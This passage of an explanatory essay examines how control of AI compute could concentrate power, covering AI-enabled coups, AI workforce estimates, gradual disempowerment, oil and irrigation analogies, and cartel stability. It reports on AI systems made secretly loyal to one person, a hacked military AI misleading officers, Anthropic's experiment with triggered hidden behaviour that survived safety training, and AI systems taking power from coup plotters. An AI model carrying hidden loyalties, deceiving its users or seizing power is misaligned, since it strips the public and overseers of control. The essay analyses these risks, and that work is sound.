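In most of these cases the target had an alternative supplier. Nayara found another email provider, Unit 8200 reportedly had Amazon, the court had openDesk, and China had Huawei. A coalition that controlled nearly all the world's AI compute could remove many of these options, and a few separate coalitions could do the same by agreeing not to serve anyone that one of them had cut off. The target might then have to build its own chip industry, which even China has not managed at Nvidia's scale. But if the target could keep its essential services running on the machines and open-weight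 models it already had, the coalition would have to threaten it with falling behind in AI, which would be slower and less certain to work than shutting down its hospitals' computers.

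## Could a small group use its computing power to seize control?

A coalition that can't get its way by cutting people off might put its machines to work on taking power directly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument has four premises:

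1. Seizing power and keeping it has always required many people's cooperation.
2. Advanced AI could replace those people, including soldiers, officials and researchers.
3. Such AI could be loyal to one person or a small group.
4. A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI.

The paper is about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. Forethought wrote in 2025 that such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers thought it could plausibly be built within five or ten years.

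In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a government puts all its most advanced AI development, and the computing for it, under a single authority called Project Prometheus. The project's director gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make later systems secretly loyal to him too. The military tests these systems, finds nothing wrong and deploys them. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

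### Do coups need many people?

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. So the first premise can't mean that most of an army has to take part in a coup.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) how so few soldiers can succeed. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. In his account, a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and avoid being on the losing side, so they go along with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable, often by seizing a broadcasting station.

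In June 1979 junior soldiers in Ghana freed Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer on trial for mutiny, and took him to the radio station to announce a takeover. The government fell after a day of fighting. In August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB attempted a coup with far greater forces, but they left Boris Yeltsin free to rally the opposition. Special forces never stormed the parliament building where he was, and the coup collapsed within three days.

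A coup needs active help from a few people and acceptance from many more, who can still stop it. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted 190–0 to end martial law, and the president gave in about six hours after declaring it.

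AI could weaken this protection by changing what soldiers believe about each other, without replacing any of them. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a group of officers hacks an AI system that most of the military uses for strategic advice. The system tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Few people resist, because each thinks the others have accepted it.

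Replacing the soldiers with robots would change more. A robot has no career to protect, and no reason to join the likely winner unless its training gives it one. If the robots are trained to be loyal to one commander, he no longer has to persuade anybody. Training them firmly to obey the law might instead make a coup harder than it is today, because he couldn't win them over with a broadcast. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI obey the law, but worries about systems whose makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.

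### What does a large share of computing add?

Compute helps with some parts of a coup much more than others.

| What the plotters need | What a large share of compute adds | What they need besides |
|---|---|---|
| AI that replaces people | More copies, for research, administration and planning | Robots and weapons, and permission to put AI into armies and ministries |
| Loyalty to a few people | Very little | Authority over how developers train and instruct the AI, and weak outside inspection |
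| Exclusive access to the best AI | A great deal, if rivals lack the machines to match it | Secrecy, and nobody publishing an equally good model |

A model's loyalty depends mainly on who trains it. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, but that doesn't let it decide how OpenAI's models behave. Oracle could in principle evict OpenAI and run an open-weight model instead, but that model would probably be less capable.

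Secret loyalty in an AI system would be harder to prevent than open loyalty because inspectors would have to find it first. Nobody has shown that it would work in a system capable of running a coup, but 80,000 Hours cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. Anthropic found that the hidden behaviour could survive ordinary safety training.

Plotters also have to trust their own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong objects that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI with aims of its own to take power instead. The plotter would have to give the AI the means of seizing power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. Forethought accepts that such a coup might succeed at first and that the AI might then remove the coup's leader. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it doesn't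 protect the public, who lose power either way.

However many chips a company owns, the state still has its laws and army, and no AI company commands troops. A Forethought paper describes one way a company could get around this. The company automates its own work, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones. The paper cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots now cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

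Today a private army would need thousands of workers, any of whom might reveal it. Automated factories would remove the need for most of those workers, but they would still need land, electricity and materials. Outsiders could follow the construction of the Abilene campus building by building, and a robot industry big enough to defeat a modern army would presumably be much larger. The plan would also depend on the government not acting before the company was ready.

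A head of state starts much closer to seizing control, with legal command of the army and the civil service. The people who carry out orders usually limit what such a leader can do. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. The most dangerous coalition may therefore be one that combines a government's authority with a few companies' computing power, though it would also include more people who could object.

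### How many AI workers could a coalition run?

The size of an AI workforce depends on the number of chips and on how much work each can do:

*AI workers = accelerators × copies per accelerator × speed × quality*

Speed is how fast each copy thinks compared with a person, and quality is how much it achieves with the same amount of thinking. With a fixed number of chips, the operator has to choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its compute. Even at human quality, they would do the work of 50 million people.

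Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* presented a similar calculation for OpenAI's actual machines in October 2025. It counts tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word.

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models. The capacity of these chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sends both suggest roughly 19 trillion tokens a day.
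2. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a model's tokens were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI could run about 80 million workers.
3. They may be worth less. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. That makes 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, which reduces the total to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.
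4. Combining the two comparisons gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The median amounts to about 15 workers per H100, with speed and quality already included. The ends of the interval are about 0.8 and 625. Applying these ratios to more recent figures gives the following:

| Machines running AI workers | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
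| OpenAI, October 2025 (480,000 H100s) | 400,000 | 7 million | 300 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025, using half its compute (870,000) | 700,000 | 13 million | 540 million |
| A coalition using half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 (10 million) | 8 million | 150 million | 6 billion |

The median for the coalition is about seven times the world's research workforce, which Forethought estimates at 20 million full-time equivalents. The high figure exceeds the number of people who have jobs. The low figure is still far above the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

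Other methods don't narrow the range. One is to divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second. For OpenAI's machines this gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though its figures imply about 70 times. Forethought also starts from the brain and estimates that an AI company could have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers by 2030. The range is this wide because estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of ten thousand.

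How much a stock of chips can do also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips, which make up about 40% of all AI compute, could produce with a large open-weight model. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests were short, but only 500 million when each request included about 128,000 tokens of input. If the model needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5, the chips could support between 220 million and 2.2 billion workers on short requests, and between 5 and 54 million on long ones. Planning a campaign or designing a weapon is probably more like the long requests.

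These workers can do only the tasks that AI can do. Most of the chips are also used for other work. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its products, which have around a billion users, according to Epoch AI. A company that moved all its compute to a secret project would lose much of its income, and its customers would notice at once.

A coup may not need a large workforce. If Singh is right, the plotters mainly have to convince a few thousand officers that the coup has succeeded, and a hundred million AI strategists would be little better at that than a thousand. A large workforce matters more for developing weapons or outgrowing another country, because there is far more work to divide up.

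### When does faster growth become dominance?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the economies of industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. Britain's early industrial lead helped it build an empire, as 80,000 Hours notes, though this took generations.

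AI could open such a gap much faster. Epoch AI points out that a country can double its number of AI chips every year, but not its population. If AI could fully substitute for people, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now, and so could the economy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a scenario from the AI Futures Project, supposes that the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. The American economy then multiplies by 2.5 each year and China's by 2, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 2.5/2 = 1.25. Two economies that start out equal end up far apart:

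*1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3*

After ten years the American economy is about nine times as large, and the post says America could easily crush its rival.

The growth rates in this example are extraordinary. In ten years, China's economy would become about 1,000 times its present size and America's about 9,500 times. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two forecasts from 2023 in which AI adds 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. If AI raised one country's growth from 2% to 4.8% a year while another's stayed at 2%, the first country's economy would gain about 31% on the second's in a decade. That gain would matter, but countries have often made larger ones without dominating others.

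Even a ninefold lead might not be decisive. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, yet the United States can't simply impose its will on Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. A decisive strategic advantage would require a way to neutralise those weapons, such as better missile defences or a method of finding every submarine. A much larger AI research workforce might discover one, but the size of the economy alone doesn't show that it would.

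Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers an economic route to the same position. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if growth keeps accelerating, a country slightly further along the same path pulls away. Suppose two otherwise identical countries are a year apart. If the leader's economy has doubled in the past year, it is twice as large as the follower's, and if it has grown tenfold, it is ten times as large. To have 99% of their combined output, the leader would have to grow about a hundredfold in a year.

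A follower may not take the same path as the leader, because it can copy the leader's methods, buy its products or spy on it. Forethought concludes that the leading country in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to.

A small share of compute gives much less of an advantage. In *Plan A*, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips, but the forecasters assume that China hides 1.5% of its compute and uses it to train dangerous military AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that China would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way. Their estimate depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which is also the main uncertainty in any forecast about a large lead.

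### Could AI research widen a small lead?

If AI can do AI research, a company with slightly better AI can use it to build the next version sooner. Hadshar says the first project to automate this research might pull rapidly ahead of everyone else, but the process might also fizzle and let the others catch up.

Which of these happens depends on whether each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose better AI makes research 10% more productive, and the resulting systems add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains level off at a total of 20%. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the one before, the gains are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and keep growing until some other input runs short.

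Compute may well be the resource that runs short, because researchers have to test their ideas on real machines. Dean expects a leading company in late 2027 to use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments. A rival with equally good AI and a fifth of the chips could still run many AI researchers, but only about a fifth as many experiments. In that case, a large share of compute would help its owner keep a lead even after good researchers became plentiful.

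An early, small-scale example of the loop came in 2025, when Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on its Gemini models, had made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This shortened the training as a whole by 1%. AI systems have since taken on a much larger share of research work, but that doesn't prove that each round of improvement produces a bigger one.

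The record for 2026 can't settle whether progress in AI has become a self-sustaining loop, because companies have been adding machines at the same time. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described growth in compute as the key physical trend behind progress. The clearest evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept accelerating while a company's supply of chips stayed the same, but no leading company has stopped expanding for long enough to test this.

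There is better evidence that having the most compute doesn't guarantee the best AI. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that Google's AI laboratory looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding tasks that AI does largely on its own. Anthropic had roughly 70% of OpenAI's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and was catching up with OpenAI in revenue. Talent, research choices and how a company divides up its machines evidently matter too. They might matter less if AI did all the research, since companies could then add research talent by buying chips.

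### Would rivals see it coming?

Governments would have strong reasons to stop a country that was about to dominate them. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in self-improving AI. But this holds only if other countries don't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its economic analysis.

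The same commenter expects spying to become much harder once AI does the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets. But data centres would still be easy to find, and Iranian drones have already hit some in the Gulf. Attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be extremely dangerous, so a rival might hesitate until it was sure of the threat.

The time other governments have to respond depends on how quickly the lead grows. In the example with annual growth of 150% and 100%, the leader is 25% ahead after one year and about twice as large after three, which leaves time for embargoes, alliances and a rival build-up. If AI research sped itself up enough to produce the same gap in a few months, other governments might not yet agree that the gap was real.

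## Could everyone else lose power without a seizure?

People could lose power gradually if the institutions around them stopped needing them. Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. If machines did most of the work, both could manage with far fewer people and might then take less notice of what people want. Governments can at least try to stop a rival that is racing ahead of them, but it would be harder to know whom to stop if power were lost in this way.

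The effect on a government's budget could be large. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles the country's income but cuts the workers' share to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 12 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 32 |
| Share of this tax that comes from wages | 69% | 27% |

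At first, a general strike would threaten most of the government's revenue. Afterwards, the government could lose all its wage tax and still collect 32, more than its earlier total of 26. It could easily afford to support everyone, but it would have less to lose by refusing.

### Two accounts of the slow route

The starting point in this example is realistic. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out, labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. They believe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because all three run on human work, and that people overlook this because they have never seen the alternative. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

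1. Companies and states that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't.
2. As they depend less on people, people lose influence over them, including the influence that comes from voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
3. Trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
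4. People eventually can't command resources or affect important decisions, and may even struggle to get food and energy.

This could happen without anyone wanting it. People might also not notice it for a long time, because they could be getting richer while their share of economic power shrank.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or could threaten the organisations' hold on power. A state whose income came from AI would have little financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people.

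Drago and Laine also explain why computing would become a more direct source of power. Talent is difficult to buy today because exceptional people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. AI that could be copied would remove these obstacles for anyone with enough chips.

The two accounts differ most on who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect the powerful organisations to remain under human control, "at least for a while", so some people would gain a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems themselves. Executives and ministers would rely on AI to advise them about systems too fast and complicated for them to follow, and they couldn't check the advice. A coalition that owned all the machines might therefore have all the formal power but decide little.

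In Drago and Laine's account, the concentration of computing determines who collects the income. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if thousands of companies owned the machines, because competition would push all of them to hand over decisions to AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out people's reactions. Every feedback loop in that paper, he thinks, makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect, as when a rumour about a bank makes customers withdraw their savings. Workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike or elect a government that restricted it long before the technology was good enough to replace them. Jedlička doesn't find this especially reassuring, because he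 expects major social conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but think each defence would rely on another institution under the same pressure. For example, if the state supported people who had lost their wages, they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. People have the most power to resist while employers and governments still need them, but the danger is also hardest to see during that period.

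### What oil did to democracy

Oil is a partial test, because it lets governments earn money without taxing many people. Political scientists call countries that live mainly on this kind of income "rentier states".

In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later on a 0-to-10 democracy scale, after allowing for income and several other differences. Oil dependence at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but agricultural exports did not.

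Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and buy loyalty. They can also spend more on security forces. Finally, growth based on oil brings fewer of the changes in education and work that tend to lead to democracy. The first two explanations would apply directly to a government that relied on income from AI.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo think this kind of comparison is misleading. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argue that lasting differences between countries, which researchers can't fully observe, may explain both their dependence on oil and their politics. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. So they compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. An earlier version, Haber and Menaldo (2009), found no link between growing dependence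 on resources and a loss of democracy. The published article concludes that, if anything, resources slightly favour democracy in the long run.

However, a long history can hide a change partway through. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) replied that foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. They argue that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after that change. On this view, the political effect depends on who receives the income, not just on where the oil is.

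Other researchers have found little or no effect. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil income per person had no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and civil rights. Treisman, in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, concludes that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in mineral income barely change the political system. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

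So oil probably helps some dictators stay in power, but there is little evidence that it destroys established democracies. That is encouraging for the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, but less so for people in China. But the comparison may understate the danger of AI, which might replace soldiers and officials. Oil money only pays them, so even the richest oil state still needs many people to obey.

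### Irrigation and autocracy

In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel linked a vital resource, water, to political power. He argued that large canals and dams needed huge workforces under central direction, and that this need produced powerful bureaucracies and despotic rulers. Critics have pointed to many irrigation systems that farmers built and ran locally.

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender tested the link statistically in "Irrigation and Autocracy" (2017). Autocrats might be more likely to build canals, so the researchers used climate and soil data to find places where irrigation could greatly increase harvests, whether or not anyone had built canals there. Countries whose farming depended on irrigation scored about 6 points lower on a 21-point democracy scale than countries with rain-fed farming. The researchers found a similar pattern among regions within countries.

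They explain it differently from Wittfogel. In dry areas, a few landowners could monopolise both the water and the land worth farming, and they used their wealth to resist democracy. Land ownership was indeed more unequal in places that depended on irrigation. These landowners resemble a coalition of computing companies more than Wittfogel's bureaucracy does, because they gained power by controlling something everyone around them needed. But dry countries differ from wet ones in many other ways, and the researchers can't rule out all of these as causes. The effect also developed over centuries, so it is weak evidence of how fast a new resource could change politics.

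Drago and Laine give an example of technology first concentrating power and then spreading it. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, which spread power more widely. The best AI accelerators are scarce, as bronze was, while a model that runs on an ordinary laptop is more like iron.

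### Computing is a different kind of resource

Computing differs from oil and water in several ways that affect how much power it gives its owner.

| | Oil | Irrigation water | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The ground | Rivers and wells | Factories, usually in another country |
| How long a holding lasts | Often decades | Many years, if rain and upkeep continue | A few years before newer chips overtake it |
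| Who must keep cooperating | Buyers and some skilled workers | Farmers and labourers | Chip suppliers, power companies and customers |

Income from computing is less secure than income from oil, at least until one coalition controls the whole chain of suppliers. A ruler can neglect much of the country for decades and still have oil, but a ruler or company that relies on a data centre has to keep buying new chips, and a foreign government may be able to block the sale.

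Short-lived chips limit what their owner can do to suppliers and allies, but they don't necessarily help ordinary people, who gain no new bargaining power from them. A state that needs ASML's machines and TSMC's factories has to stay on good terms with the Netherlands and Taiwan, which it can do while ignoring its own citizens.

Customers are a more useful check. AI companies earn most of their money from consumers and from businesses that sell to consumers, so they would lose many of these sales if wages collapsed. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could increasingly trade with each other, and that rich owners would still have plans to pay for, such as settling Mars. This is possible, but an economy that runs mainly on such projects would be very different from today's American economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

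The income from AI also has to reach the state. If companies could move their profits to low-tax countries, a government might lose tax revenue from wages without collecting much from AI. It would then be poor and dependent on the companies, unlike a rich oil state.

### Money in politics

Companies can also gain influence while governments still need people. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024. OpenAI spent $1.8 million, almost seven times what it spent in 2023.

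The industry has since put much larger sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI and opposes some who want stricter rules. The $125 million is under 1% of the roughly $15 billion that all sides spent on the 2024 federal elections, but the fund can concentrate its money on a few contests.

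The cryptocurrency industry used this approach in 2024, when it spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticised it. Brown lost, though he might well have lost anyway, since Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points. Other politicians could still see that the industry might spend heavily against them if they criticised it.

AI companies don't all want the same policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour more regulation. As long as companies finance opposing sides, politicians can get money without accepting one coalition's terms. But companies still pay for much of the advertising that voters see on both sides of the debate.

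In their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe AI as a technology that magnifies power. A campaign group with few staff can use it to organise volunteers, and a lobbying firm can use it to draft hundreds of amendments. They think its effect on democracy depends largely on who uses it and for what.

### Private rules

The political scientist Allison Stanger is more worried about the rules that companies write for everyone who uses their systems. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that people increasingly read, remember and make decisions through AI, while a few companies decide who may use it and on what terms. Users can't vote on these rules, and they find it hard to leave because a competitor's system won't have the information they have given their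 current one over months of conversation.

Stanger gives the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model to about 50 chosen partners instead of releasing it publicly. She accepts that this may have been responsible but objects that one company made the decision without any public process. In June, President Trump responded by setting up a voluntary arrangement that gives officials up to 30 days' early access to certain models, but the process for choosing those models is classified.

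Stanger doubts that companies can supervise themselves. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post, and eventually provided more than $200 million for it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board.

Running AI on people's own machines wouldn't automatically solve the problem either. Nvidia and Microsoft have announced a laptop chip that Stanger says can run a model nearly as capable as the best ones. But the software's maker could still change what the AI is allowed to do, as it can with an operating system.

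Stanger overstates some of this. She describes companies that both train models and own the machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so the owners of those machines have power over both companies too. Her claim that users have no way to leave is also too strong, because several companies offer similar chatbots and anyone can download an open-weight model. Leaving would be much harder for a hospital or tax office that had rebuilt its daily work around one company's system.

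She proposes letting people take their accumulated data to another provider, much as they can keep a phone number. She also wants local institutions such as libraries to run small AI systems for their communities, with open connections between them. Her plan also includes identity checks for dangerous uses and a technical way to prove what a machine is running without revealing users' data.

Taiwan provides some evidence that the public can help write the rules. In 2024, 447 citizens discussed how online platforms should deal with fake investment advertisements. The government had recruited them by text-message lottery to represent the population. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months the government passed a law making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements. Stanger also reports that trust in Taiwan's government rose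 from about 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020. These figures come from Audrey Tang, who was the minister responsible for much of this work. A change of government and a successful early response to Covid-19 could explain much of the rise in trust.

### Do voters still matter?

American voters may already have little influence. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on what the government did, after accounting for the views of rich people and interest groups. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) showed that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, a smaller advantage than Gilens and Page's result suggests.

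Stronger evidence comes from Brazil, where Thomas Fujiwara (2015) studied the switch from paper ballots to electronic voting in the 1990s. Many people who read poorly had been spoiling their paper ballots by mistake. The machines allowed their votes to count, and state governments then spent a larger share of their budgets on health care. Less educated mothers also had fewer underweight babies. The people whose votes now counted had not become more productive or harder to replace at work, so their votes probably caused these changes.

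Pensioners are another problem for the theory. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet public pensions are the largest cash benefit in most rich democracies. One reason is presumably that they vote. Another is that workers, whom the state does need, expect to grow old and so support pensions too.

AI policy has not always followed the industry's wishes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, although several large technology companies had supported the idea. Local residents have also been able to delay or block many data centres because the projects needed land, water and planning permission, which compute cannot replace.

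### Would governments share the income?

Some resource-rich governments have shared a great deal. Norway has saved its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it.

Dictatorships vary widely in how well their people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan fought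 a long rebellion in the 1970s. If AI could find and stop rebels early, future rulers might not feel that pressure.

Even in a democracy, protecting a public payment can be harder than starting one. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and since then the state has generally paid less than the old formula would require. Alaskans had strong reasons to defend the dividend and elected the officials who controlled it, but they still lost part of it.

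People may also have leverage through the information they produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and other groups negotiate together over whether AI companies may use their work. This could give them income and influence without ordinary employment. It would work only while the companies still needed new information from people and couldn't take it without permission.

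Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their revenue to see whether they are starting to depend less on their people. Corporate taxes of all kinds provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By this measure, rich democracies still depended heavily on taxing people's wages and spending. A large increase in the corporate share would be a warning sign, although it could also mean that voters had persuaded their governments to tax AI companies more.

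## Would a few coalitions check one another or rule together?

If one ruler controls nearly all computing, a country that can't get any from that ruler has no other major supplier. With three coalitions, it can ask the other two. This helps if they compete for its business, but not if they have agreed to turn it away.

Rival powers have done both. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan in Egypt, partly because Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union financed the dam instead. Persia had spent decades playing Britain off against Russia, but in 1907 the two rivals divided it into zones of influence without consulting its government. Computing coalitions could make a similar deal by promising to stay out of each other's regions. Each customer would then have only one supplier, even though the world had several.

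### When does sharing pay better than competing?

Economists study this choice in cartels, groups of companies that agree not to compete. A cartel is easier to keep together if it has few members, they can see what the others are doing, and newcomers can't undercut them. The scenario assumes there are only a few computing coalitions, their data centres are visible from space, and chokepoints in the chip supply would keep most newcomers out.

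In the standard model, *n* equal members share a total profit of 1 in each period, so each receives 1/*n*. A member can cheat by charging slightly less than the others, which wins it the whole profit for one period. The others respond with a permanent price war, and nobody makes a profit again. Let *δ* be the weight that members give to next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the agreement is worth

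*(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ))*

and cheating is worth 1. The agreement can therefore last if

*δ ≥ 1 − 1/n*

This is 0.5 for two members, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Each extra member reduces what the others get by cooperating, while a member that cheats still takes everything.

A period here is the time the other members need to notice cheating and respond. Suppose members value next year's profit at 90% of this year's. If cheating comes to light after a year, *δ* is 0.9, and ten members can keep an agreement. If it takes four years, *δ* is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and three members can't. A new data centre would be hard to hide for four years, but it is harder to see what its chips are doing. Kokotajlo, the lead forecaster behind *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez in an interview that it is relatively easy to track where chips are and whether they are on. Finding a way to tell whether they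 are training a model or just running one probably needs more research. Coalitions could therefore police a limit on capacity more easily than a limit on research.

The model also assumes that a company that cheats has enough spare machines to serve everyone. A company without spare machines gains little by cutting its prices, but if its partners are short of machines too, they have little capacity to punish it with a price war. Meeting the condition means only that an agreement could last. Permanent competition is just as stable in the model, so somebody still has to bring the members together.

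Suppliers of computing have colluded before, when several makers of computer memory fixed prices between 1999 and 2002. Samsung later paid a $300 million fine in the United States and Hynix paid $185 million, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators. These three companies now make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators. A government broke up that cartel, but a government might be much less willing to break up one it belonged to.

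### When cheating could win everything

A company that cuts its prices doesn't normally get to rule its competitors. A coalition that made a breakthrough in AI might. Suppose that a cheat wins everything for good with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. Cooperation is still worth 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)), but cheating is now worth *p*/(1 − *δ*). The patience term is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving

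*p ≤ 1/n*

Three members can't sustain an agreement, however patient they are, if a member who cheats has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. Patience doesn't help because a more patient member puts more value on both future cooperation and permanent victory.

| | Price-cutting | Bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| What the cheat gains | All the profit for one period | Everything for good, with probability *p* |
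| How the others respond | A permanent price war | They can't, if the bid succeeds |
| Agreement can last if | *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n* | *p* ≤ 1/*n* |
| Three members | *δ* of at least 0.67 | *p* of at most 33% |
| Ten members | *δ* of at least 0.9 | *p* of at most 10% |

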